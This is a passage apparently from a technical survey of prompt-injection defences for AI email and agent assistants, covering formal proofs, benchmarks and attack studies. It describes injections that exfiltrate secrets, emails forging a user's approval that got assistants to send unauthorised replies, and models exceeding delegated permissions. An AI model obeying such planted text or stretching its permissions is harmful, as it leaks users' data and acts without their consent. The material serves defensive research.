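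For a run *r*, let Sec(*r*) be the secrets, Act(*r*) the attacker's inputs and Obs(*r*) what the attacker observes. Two runs *r*₁ and *r*₂ form a leak if Act(*r*₁) = Act(*r*₂) but Obs(*r*₁) ≠ Obs(*r*₂). The same email has then produced different observations, which tells the attacker something about the secrets. Relative security requires that for every such pair, the reference agent has two runs *v*₁ and *v*₂ with

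Sec(*v*₁) = Sec(*r*₁), Sec(*v*₂) = Sec(*r*₂), Act(*v*₁) = Act(*v*₂) and Obs(*v*₁) ≠ Obs(*v*₂)

Each reference run must also start with the same memory as the run it matches, but the attacker's email may be different. If an injected email makes the assistant reveal whether the user is free on Monday, this is not a new leak, because a genuine meeting request would make the reference agent reveal it too. But if an injection makes the assistant send a password reset code it holds, the assistant is insecure, because no email would make the reference agent send the code.

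Letting the reference agent receive a different email creates a loophole. Suppose a plan lets anyone guess the user's PIN once and says whether the guess is right. If an injection makes the agent send the whole PIN to an attacker, the attacker can distinguish any two PINs. An attacker of the reference agent can also distinguish them, by guessing one of the two. The agent therefore counts as relatively secure, even though one guess reveals far less than the whole PIN. Dongol also defines a stricter version, in which the reference agent's email can't depend on the secrets, and this agent doesn't satisfy it.

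### What the attacker can see and do

Each result in PlanTERS holds for a stated kind of attacker, described along three axes.

- **Observation:** an event-level attacker sees the content and order of the messages that reach it. A step-level attacker also sees when they arrive. A further version sees which calls the monitor refuses, for example through error messages.
- **Control of the model:** the attacker chooses which texts the model treats as instructions and when it obeys them, but the timing has to follow a schedule fixed in advance.
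- **Injection:** an obeyed instruction may make a single tool call, with anything in the agent's memory as its arguments. In other versions it may run a whole program, or only falsify an answer from a quarantined model.

The event-level definition compares only runs in which the same number of messages reach the attacker between one untrusted read and the next. If an injection made the agent send a message only when a secret bit was 1, the attacker would learn the bit from whether a message arrived, but the definition wouldn't count this as a leak.

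### Removing tools before the first email takes effect

In one of Dongol's examples, which resembles our mail assistant, the plan looks up the user's account number, reads an email and shows a summary. A hostile email contains an instruction to fetch a web address that includes the account number. The plan never fetches a web address, so fetching this one would be a new leak.

A fence prevents it by having the monitor revoke the fetch tool in the same step that the agent reads the email. The model can still request the web page, but the monitor silently blocks the request, and the plan continues to the summary.

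The fence theorem covers every plan, every choice of which texts the model obeys, and every schedule. The agent is relatively secure at the event level if two conditions hold:

1. At the first untrusted read, the monitor revokes every tool that an injected instruction could call.
2. Nothing restores those tools afterwards.

The theorem assumes that each injected instruction makes a single call. The proof compares the agent with the reference agent step by step. When the model obeys an injection, the monitor denies the call and nothing visible changes, so the reference agent waits. At every other step, both agents do the same thing. Each run of the agent therefore matches a reference run with the same secrets, emails and messages. This match is stronger than relative security requires, so the fence avoids the loopholes about guesses and silent runs.

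A plan can also remove the sending tool itself, by calling a lock, but the position of the lock matters:

| Order of steps | What an injection can send |
|---|---|
| Read the email, read a secret, lock | The secret and anything already in memory |
| Read the email, lock, read a secret | Anything already in memory |
| Lock, read the email | Nothing |

Only the early lock is secure against every single-call injection. Locking just before the agent reads the secret can fail because an agent often has private data left over from an earlier task.

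An assistant with a fence around its email tool can't answer an email after reading it. Relative security doesn't measure this loss of usefulness, because the reference agent has the same monitor and can't answer either. By the same reasoning, a monitor that denies every call is relatively secure, so developers have to measure usefulness separately.

An assistant that runs all day also needs the monitor to restore its tools at some point. If the monitor does this while an old email is still in the model's context, the model can then obey an injection in that email. Restoring the tools only at the start of a fresh session is secure, provided that the model can't keep obeying injections forever and so prevent the plan from continuing.

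### Approving a tool or an exact message

User approval lets an agent act after it has read untrusted text. In another of Dongol's examples, an assistant runs in a loop, reading an email, getting the user's approval for a reply and sending the reply. The assistant also has private data in memory, but the plan never sends that data.

If the approval allows the next use of the email tool, whatever the message, a hostile email can make the model send the private data to the attacker right after the user approves the reply. This uses up the approval, so the monitor blocks the real reply.

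If the approval covers only the exact reply, the monitor blocks the private data. An injected call can succeed only if it sends the approved text. Dongol proves that this design is relatively secure at the event level for any injection that tries to send email, again provided the model can't obey injections forever. The agent then sends every approved reply and no other email.

An attacker who can measure time may still learn whether the private data are identical to the approved reply. If they are, the injected call goes through and the reply is sent one step early. This matters little for a long message, but it could matter if both were "yes" or "no".

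The proof treats the approval as a trusted input. It doesn't cover a user whom the email has persuaded to approve a harmful reply.

### Twenty-five small agents

Dongol applied the framework to 25 small agents. Ten are secure and nine leak. Whether the other six are secure depends on what the attacker sees, what an injection can do or how the model behaves. Many of the findings that an agent is secure cover only one or two particular attacks, so they don't show that a defence stops every injection.

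One agent limits web fetches to the address of a newsletter. It is secure against the two attacks Dongol modelled, one that tries to send a secret to the attacker's site and one that fetches the newsletter. But a third injection could make the agent fetch the newsletter only if the secret is 0. A step-level attacker would then learn whether the secret is 0 from whether the fetch happens, even though the permitted address contains no private data.

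In another case, the injection overwrites the text that the plan is about to send. A fence doesn't help, because the plan itself sends the text. Running the injected program on a temporary copy of the memory prevents this leak.

Two agents use tags like CaMeL's. The first gives a quarantined model an email and the user's private notes, then asks it to write a reply. The monitor blocks the reply because it may contain the notes, so the agent is secure but never sends a reply. The second agent sends "1" or "0" depending on the quarantined model's answer. Both messages are public and pass the check, but the choice between them leaks one bit of information about the notes. CaMeL's strict mode, which Dongol didn't model, is designed to prevent this leak.

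The framework also shows how a learned defence can enter a proof as an assumption about the model. Spotlighting marks untrusted text and tells the model not to obey it. If the marking preserves the text, then for every model there is another possible model that treats the marked text exactly as the first treats the original, so spotlighting adds nothing to a theorem that must cover every model. If the theorem covers only models that respect the marking, the agent is secure, but whether a real model always respects it has to be tested.

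The full proof is about 31,600 lines across 89 Isabelle/HOL files. Dongol generated the theorems and proofs with the help of Anthropic's Claude Code, and Isabelle checked every proof. People compared the definitions and theorems with the paper's text.

### Attacks that leak nothing

PlanTERS covers only leaks. An injection that makes an agent pay a stranger a fixed sum may reveal nothing private, so an agent can satisfy relative security and still lose the user's money. *Relativising Integrity and Robustness* (Dongol, 2026) extends the method to such attacks.

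An agent has relative integrity if an attacker can't make it act in a way that the reference agent never would, given the same trusted inputs. The comparison includes the order of events, so delaying a payment until after the user has cancelled it counts as a violation.

Suppose the user asks an agent to pay the invoice in Bob's latest email. If the invoice also asks for a second payment to Mallory and the agent makes it, relative integrity fails, because no invoice can make the reference agent pay twice. But if the invoice tells the agent to change the payee to Mallory and the agent does so, relative integrity holds, because the reference agent would also pay Mallory if her name were in the payee field. The weakness is in the plan, which lets an email choose the payee.

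Leaks and unwanted actions can still combine in a way that neither property catches. Dongol therefore defines relative robustness, which requires the same reference runs to reproduce both the leak and the actions. It gave these results for models of four agents:

| Agent | Relative security | Relative integrity | Relative robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo's banking agent, which pays a bill and an attacker | Holds | Fails | Fails |
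| Microsoft 365 Copilot under the EchoLeak attack, which put user data in an image's web address | Fails | Holds | Fails |
| GitHub Copilot under an attack that turned off its approval prompts and ran a command | Holds | Fails | Fails |
| A support desk where a model checks customers' credentials | Holds | Holds | Fails |

In the support desk, an email can persuade the model that it has already verified the customer, so the agent reveals an order to someone who doesn't know the credential. Relative security and integrity both hold despite this, because the reference agent also lets people test a guessed credential and gives the same reply to a genuine customer. But the injected email can get the agent to reveal the orders of two customers with different credentials, and no single email can do that with the reference agent.

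This can happen with real models. In the online game Tensor Trust, players protected accounts with prompts that told a model to admit only people who knew a secret code. One 18-character input got into 43 accounts, which had 36 different codes between them. Dongol selected these accounts as examples, so they don't show how common the failure is. Having ordinary software check the secret code fixes the problem.

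The fence theorem also holds for relative integrity and robustness. A fence therefore protects the banking agent, but it also blocks payment of the user's own bill. A list of known billers would allow that payment and still stop payments to strangers, but an injection could make the agent pay a listed biller twice.

### What has to be true outside the proof

Besides a fixed plan, PlanTERS makes several assumptions about the system it describes:

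- A trusted program carries out the plan, so the model can't skip or change a step.
- Every tool call and every read of untrusted text passes through the monitor, one at a time.
- In the basic version, the attacker can't see refused calls. Showing the user a summary must not have visible effects either, such as loading an image from the attacker's server.
- Starting a new session removes everything the model has kept from untrusted text.
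- Attackers can't write to sources that the plan trusts. A calendar that accepts invitations from outsiders doesn't qualify.
- A tool's reply doesn't depend on the call. This excludes a search engine run by the attacker, who could read the query and tailor the results.

The theorems also don't cover a model that decides when to obey by looking at a secret or at the monitor's responses.

In an attack called SpAIware, a web page made ChatGPT save an instruction in its long-term memory, which was loaded into every later conversation. A fence that treated this memory as a normal part of a new session would restore the tools while the hostile instruction was still present. Treating the memory as untrusted text corrects the model of the attack. Louck's checked memory system follows a similar principle.

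PlanTERS's largest exclusion is agents whose language model chooses every call. They have no fixed plan, so there is no reference agent to compare them with. OpenAI's Codex and the mail assistant we began with both work this way. Chrome's planner reads web pages as it works, so PlanTERS doesn't cover it either. PlanTERS is better suited to designs like CaMeL, or to a fixed routine such as a daily mail summary.

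LLMbda's theorem is broader, because a developer can write an LLMbda program that loops and lets the model choose every call. The theorem still holds for such an agent, but after the agent reads an email in its main conversation, label creep limits what it can do, and it may be unable to finish its task.

### From a proof to running code

The agents in PlanTERS are mathematical models, and no theorem connects them to a particular product, so a developer has to show that the real software meets each assumption. Some assumptions are fairly easy to check, such as the assumption that nothing bypasses the monitor. It holds if the agent program itself checks and carries out every tool call and web fetch, as AgentDojo's does. It does not hold for an agent with an unmonitored browser.

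The models also simplify real attacks. Dongol modelled the known attack in which a public GitHub issue makes an agent publish private data, here through a pull request. In the model, the agent has already read the private data and its plan is only to show a summary. The fence blocks the injected pull request. In the reported case, however, the user had asked the agent to address the issues. That might legitimately require a pull request, which the fence would also block.

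Garby and colleagues wrote LLMbda's interpreter in Lean and proved theorems about the same program that calls the model. Another machine-checked theorem shows that the interpreter's results have exactly the probabilities given by the language's mathematical definition, provided that the model's responses follow the assumed distribution.

The proof doesn't cover the code that sends requests over the network or the external tools that a real agent would use. The AgentDojo tests simulated the bank and its files inside LLMbda. A developer who connected the agent to a real inbox would have to write the code that labels each email, and the theorem doesn't cover mistakes in those labels.

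## Tasks in which untrusted content must decide the action

A fixed plan or a fence protects the mail assistant by preventing a stranger's email from determining the assistant's next action. This protection doesn't work when the user wants the action to depend on the email's contents.

Suppose the user says, "Answer my accountant's email and do what she asks." The email contains a request to send the account number to an auditor and a claim that the user approved this last week. If the user did approve it, the assistant should send the number, but if not, the "auditor" may be a thief, and the email can be word for word the same in both cases.

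An assistant that lets nothing in the email affect its actions can't do this task, because the user's request doesn't mention an auditor or an account number. An assistant that acts on the claim will send the number to anyone who writes that the user approved it. Looking for text that changes the assistant's behaviour doesn't help either, because, as *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out, legitimate evidence also changes a model's behaviour.

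*Trident* (2026), which describes a defence for such tasks, sorts requests by how much they leave to outside content. A request to tell Jane that the user will be 15 minutes late leaves nothing to outside content. A request to finish the pending tasks in Jane's email about a weekend buffet specifies the source and the subject but not the actions. "Do what Jane's email says" specifies only the source, so no policy can always distinguish what the user intended from what an attacker wants. The accountant's email is an example of this last kind. Designs that fix the whole plan in advance exclude such tasks, and *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* (2026) gives the example of completing every action item in incoming mail.

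### Contextual integrity

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, argue that prompt injection is becoming a problem of judgement rather than one of separating instructions from data. They analyse it with contextual integrity, a theory of privacy that Helen Nissenbaum set out in 2004. The theory treats a flow of information as appropriate if it fits the norms of its context. A patient's test results may go to a doctor, for example, but not to an employer. Five parameters describe each flow:

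| Parameter | Meaning | In the accountant example |
|---|---|---|
| Sender | Who passes the information on | The user, through the assistant |
| Recipient | Who receives it | The auditor |
| Subject | Whom it is about | The user |
| Information type | What kind of information it is | A bank account number |
| Transmission principle | The condition under which it may flow | The user has approved it |

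An agent has to identify these parameters, decide whether the flow fits the norms, and keep different flows separate. An attacker can interfere at each step by misrepresenting the flow, arguing that a different norm applies, or mixing a forbidden request with a permitted one. In the accountant example, the attacker only needs to supply a false transmission principle.

### Emails that differ in one clause

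To test detectors on such claims, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian had a language model write pairs of business emails with nearly the same length, tone and content. In one pair, a finance department sends a reminder about an expense report. In the hostile version, the department says it has already cleared the user's assistant to send confirmations, but the user has asked only for a summary. In the harmless version, the department invites the user to have the assistant send a confirmation, and the user has asked the assistant to send confirmations.

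On these pairs, Meta's detector Prompt Guard had an AUC between 0.43 and 0.59, where 0.5 is chance. This isn't surprising, because the hostile emails contain no command to override anything and the detector never receives the user's request. The model that wrote the pairs also had instructions to avoid familiar attack phrases, so the result doesn't indicate how Prompt Guard performs on ordinary injections.

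In a related test of delegation, safety training made a model more likely to send unauthorised replies. The 70-billion-parameter version of Meta SecAlign sent them 88.2% of the time, compared with 54.0% for its base model. SecAlign's training penalises obeying planted commands, and a statement that the user has already approved something isn't a command. This would explain why the training didn't help, but it is less clear why it made the model worse.

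### Forging the user's approval

Given the original hostile emails, Claude Sonnet 4.6 sent an unauthorised reply in only 0.67% of cases. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian then had a second copy of the same model rewrite the emails for 150 scenarios. In each scenario, the user had asked for something like a summary, which did not authorise the assistant to send anything. The attacking copy made three separate series of attempts, with up to 15 emails in each, and a judge model reported which false claims the assistant had accepted.

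The attack succeeded in 96.7% of scenarios. The most common method was to forge an earlier message from the user. When the sender claimed that the user had given permission, the assistant identified the claim as unverified and refused, but it treated the same permission in a forged user message as the user's own instruction. Feedback helped the attacker, though the first email already worked in 61.4% of cases.

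The best emails also worked unchanged on other models, succeeding 92.6% of the time against Gemini 3 Pro, 89.3% against GPT-5.2 and 63.3% against GPT-5.4. All of these models now have successors that may be more careful. The assistant in the test also had instructions to act directly when appropriate and not to ask the user for permission. This ruled out the most sensible response to a doubtful claim, so the 96.7% applies only to an assistant that has to decide alone.

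In another version, the attacker could not invent approval and could use only arguments, such as the harm a delay would cause. An email might say that an important client has been waiting for days and may leave. Depending on whether that is true, the sentence is either a good reason to reply or an attack. These arguments rarely worked on Claude Sonnet 4.6 but succeeded 79.0% of the time against GPT-5.2, which had permission to check with the user when unsure. The attacker sometimes broke the rules and claimed approval anyway, so Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian treat this figure as illustrative.

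### Stretching a real permission

Agents also misjudge permissions when nobody is attacking them. In 300 scenarios, a user let an assistant handle certain requests from a colleague, and the colleague then asked for something beyond that permission. In some runs, the assistant had already handled one to ten permitted requests, which gave it examples of what the user had in mind.

In another 100 scenarios, a colleague forwarded an email from an outside contact and asked the assistant to do something permitted, such as creating a ticket. In the same thread, the colleague also asked it to write to the contact, which the user hadn't approved. In half of the tests, the user had explicitly said that external email needed their approval.

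| Model | Requests beyond the permission carried out: no history | With history | Unapproved external emails: no stated limit | With a stated limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 29.9% | 7.0% | 6% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 36.2% | 24.5% | 34% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 32.2% | 24.2% | Not reported | Not reported |
| GPT-5.2 | Not reported | Not reported | 65% | 12% |

History made the models more careful without making them less useful, since they still carried out more than 90% of permitted requests. But an attacker who controls the early requests could influence how broadly the assistant interprets the permission.

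Some of the failures are debatable. In one scenario, the user says the assistant can make or update tasks when a colleague asks, and the colleague asks it to raise a task's priority. The test counts raising the priority as going beyond the permission, but many people would call it an update. Real users give permission just as loosely, so better models won't remove every such disagreement.

### Why the two error rates add up to one

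Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian prove that no assistant can avoid both kinds of error if it can't tell the two situations apart. Let *o* be everything the assistant has to go on when it decides, including the email, its memory and the result of every check. Suppose that *o* is the same in two situations:

- In *w*⁺, the user approved the request, so sending the account number is right.
- In *w*⁻, an attacker made up the approval, so sending the number is wrong.

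Let *p* be the probability that the assistant sends the number after observing *o*. Since *o* is the same in both situations, *p* is too. The assistant makes an error in *w*⁻ with probability *p*, by sending the number, and in *w*⁺ with probability 1 − *p*, by withholding it. Therefore

*p* + (1 − *p*) = 1

Training can change *p*, but the two error rates always sum to 1, so at least one of them is ½ or more. An assistant that always makes the same decision after observing *o* is always wrong in one of the two situations.

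The sum can be lower if genuine and forged emails differ slightly. The limit that Fei and colleagues proved for forged records implies that the sum is at least 1 − *d*, where *d* measures how much the two kinds of text differ.

The algebra is simple, but the theorem matters in practice only if such pairs of situations exist. That depends on what the assistant can verify and what the attacker can control. If a trusted source correctly reports whether the user approved the request, *o* differs between the two situations and the theorem doesn't apply. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian acknowledge that they haven't proved that every deployment contains such a pair. The "always" in the paper's title rests instead on their informal argument that attackers can invent endless contexts while each check covers only some of them, so fully autonomous agents will face this ambiguity more and more often.

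The theorem also doesn't say that the two errors are equally bad. Suppose that a share *q* of such emails are forged, that acting on a forged one costs *C*, and that refusing a genuine one costs *B*. Acting is the better choice on average only if

*qC* < (1 − *q*)*B*

If a stolen account number is 100 times as bad as an annoyed accountant, the assistant should act only if fewer than one in 101 such emails is forged. An attacker who discovers that the assistant acts on these emails can send more forged ones, which raises *q*.

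### Checking the claim against a trusted record

The assistant can sometimes look for evidence that the attacker can't forge. If an email quotes an earlier message from the user, ordinary code can search the user's sent mail for it. This should expose the most common forgery in the adaptive test. Neither this search nor a valid signature would help if the email said the user had agreed by phone.

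A record is useful only if the agent consults it. *SEAM* (2026) tested computer-use agents on tasks where the evidence of harm was in an email they didn't need to open. The agents opened it in at most 6% of runs and carried out the harmful action in more than 92%. They stopped in eight of the nine runs where they opened the email. Developers should therefore make important checks compulsory instead of leaving them to the model.

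*Trident* builds such a check into its policies. In its main example, the user's manager has forwarded a caterer's email, and the user tells the agent to handle the request in it. The email contains an invoice, but an attacker has added new bank details. Before the agent reads the email, a model selects a rule that allows one payment of up to $5,000 to an account in the company's vendor records. The email can influence which of three approved vendors gets paid, but it can't supply an account number. No trusted record contains the correct amount, so an attacker could still inflate the invoice up to the cap.

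*CONTINUITY* (2026) uses a similar idea under the name "typed release". Banning all outside influence would make an agent useless, so the system lets one checked value, such as an invoice amount, fill one field of one particular action.

### Limiting how much an email can decide

Trident keeps the email away from its planner, as the dual-model design does, and also limits how much information the planner can get from the quarantined model. Each question with *n* possible answers uses log₂ *n* bits of a fixed budget. A question about whether the email contains an invoice uses one bit, and a question about which of three vendors sent it uses about 1.58. A second budget limits the information the planner can get from whether a call succeeded or failed.

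If the two budgets are β and σ bits, an attacker can choose among at most 2^(β+σ) courses of action when everything else is fixed. This bound holds whatever the models do, and Lean has checked the proof. But the bound doesn't measure how harmful those courses of action are.

The number of possible courses of action doubles with each bit, so a total budget of 24 bits already allows nearly 17 million. In tests with no effective limit, a typical task used 19 to 26 bits of the first budget and 5 to 10 of the second. The protection in these tests therefore came from hiding the text, from the policies and from the user's review of requests.

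The tests used ReplanInject, a benchmark of 45 tasks, of which 43 leave part of the plan to outside content. The attack is always inside the content that the agent has to read. In the table, the completion rates are for runs under attack, and the attack success rates assume a user who rejects every request that shows the attacker's action:

| Defence | GPT-4.1: completed | GPT-4.1: attack success | Claude Sonnet 4.5: completed | Claude Sonnet 4.5: attack success |
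|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.2% | 68.1% | 58.9% | 12.9% |
| CaMeL | 9.8% | 0.0% | 8.8% | 0.0% |
| Fides, no approvals | 5.1% | 0.1% | 3.3% | 0.0% |
| Fides, with approvals | 36.6% | 0.0% | 75.2% | 0.0% |
| Progent | 35.4% | 11.9% | 55.7% | 5.8% |
| Trident | 54.2% | 0.0% | 64.4% | 0.0% |

CaMeL and Fides without approvals stop the attacks but complete few tasks, as we'd expect when the content has to determine the plan. Trident does much better overall, but in the 18 tasks where the content determines which actions to take, it completed only 22.0% to 41.4% of attacked runs, depending on the model.

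Trident's security on the hardest tasks also depends on the user. If the user approved every request, attacks would succeed at most 4.8% of the time across the benchmark. On the three tasks that told the agent to follow the instructions in a text, the rate would be between 13.9% and 27.8%. Attacks designed for Trident raised the overall rate with GPT-4.1 from 4.1% to 10.0%, although each attack succeeded only if the user approved a request that showed the attacker's action.

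### Asking the user

The user knows whether they approved sending the account number to an auditor, so asking them fully resolves the accountant case if they pay attention. For other claims, the user may know no more than the assistant. A user asked to pay a supplier's new bank account, for example, has to phone the supplier to find out whether the account is real.

People also stop paying attention when an agent asks too often, which Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls approval fatigue. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission requests. Most of these requests are probably harmless, so Anthropic also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, replacing one request partway through each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of testers rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17%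 early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

The testers weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose, so real users might be more careful. Still, these figures make a security argument that relies on an attentive user look weak. If Trident's users approved the attacker's requests as often as Anthropic's testers approved the dangerous command, about 3.5% of attacks on GPT-4.1 would succeed instead of none.

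Poor approval requests make the problem worse. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the request didn't make the effect clear. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) notes that some products ask only whether to allow an action, without giving the user enough information to decide. Even when approval covers only one exact action, the proof in *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) has to assume that the user decides from the trusted details and ignores the agent's explanation.

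Asking fewer and better questions should help. Anthropic's users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents, compared with 3% of individual requests, which suggests that they read the plans. Prudentia also reduces the number of requests by letting users endorse a whole email, but here the user would be vouching for the auditor's address too. Kolluri and colleagues chose not to let users release private data in the same way, because whether a disclosure is appropriate depends so much on the situation. Their agent asks about each disclosure separately.

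Anthropic has replaced most requests with a classifier that checks each action. It caught 89% of the same dangerous commands, far more than the testers did, but those commands were obviously dangerous. A request to send an account number to an auditor is not obviously dangerous. The classifier has no record of what the user said on the phone, so at best it can block the email and ask the user.

### Making mistakes cheaper

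A developer can also reduce the harm from acting on a false claim. Trident's payment cap does this, and so does having the agent save a copy of a file before changing it.

Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, rated 536 agent tools on a five-level scale of how easily someone can reverse their effects. A guard based on these ratings stopped for approval in all 29 recorded runs where it could link an attack to a particular action. A simpler rule that only distinguished reading from writing caught 18 of them. The guard added nine approval requests over 1,209 harmless runs, which should cause little fatigue. In further experiments, whether a change was reversible depended on what the system had saved beforehand and what had happened since.

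A system can undo an action only within its own domain. *Parallax* (2026) acknowledges that its rollback can't recall a sent email or a published message, and recommends human approval for such actions. The account number example is one such case. The assistant could save the reply as a draft, but the user would then have to check it, which is another approval.

### Better judgement in the model

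Some of the failures are clear misreadings of the evidence. When an email from someone else quotes the user, a careful assistant would treat the quotation as the sender's claim. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian suggest training models on pairs of scenarios that look alike but differ in what the user has delegated. The 0% rates in the mixed-request test show that two models could already respect a limit when the user stated it.

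Models could still do much better at these tasks. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) planted different texts in records that other people had written, such as the subject line of a friend's payment. In ten tasks, AgentDojo's standard attack fooled none of the models, but the planted text that every model acted on most often was a plausible instruction from someone other than the record's author. Models can also make mistakes when nobody is attacking them. In *Capable but Careless* (2026), GPT-5.4 had to turn a to-do list into an update for sharing, and it included a reminder about a biopsy.

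*The Agent Knew* (2026) describes a probe on an agent's internal activations that tracks whether the agent believes an action is authorised. On AgentDojo, it flagged only 7% and 9% of the injected actions in two models, at a threshold that also flagged 10% of harmless ones. The agents had mistaken the injected text for the user's own instruction, so they believed the actions were authorised.

Better judgement can reduce errors that come from misreading the available evidence. If the evidence is missing, the theorem implies that a more sceptical assistant will stop more attacks but also refuse more genuine requests.

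### When the user carries out the attack

The original task, summarising the day's mail, does not require the assistant to act on any email, but a hostile email can still do harm. Suppose it makes the assistant report that a supplier has changed its bank details, and the user then sends a payment to the attacker. A monitor would have no forbidden tool call to block, because the user made the payment.

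*PIArena* (2026), a platform for testing injections, includes several attacks that work entirely through the model's answer. They make the model recommend a product, pass on a phishing link, or falsely report that a service is down or that the user's subscription has expired. Narisetty and colleagues note that CaMeL explicitly doesn't aim to prevent such harms, and that the problem will grow as people act on more text written by agents. Trident doesn't prevent these harms either.

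A developer can limit the damage with the map-reduce design, which summarises each email separately. The program can also show the sender's verified address beside each entry and mark the summary as untrusted. But the user asked for a summary to avoid reading the emails, and will probably believe most of it.

A false summary can also undermine user approval as a safeguard for other actions. If the summary says that the accountant has confirmed the auditor's address, the user is more likely to approve sending the account number there. The monitor will then treat that approval as the user's own decision and allow the email to be sent.
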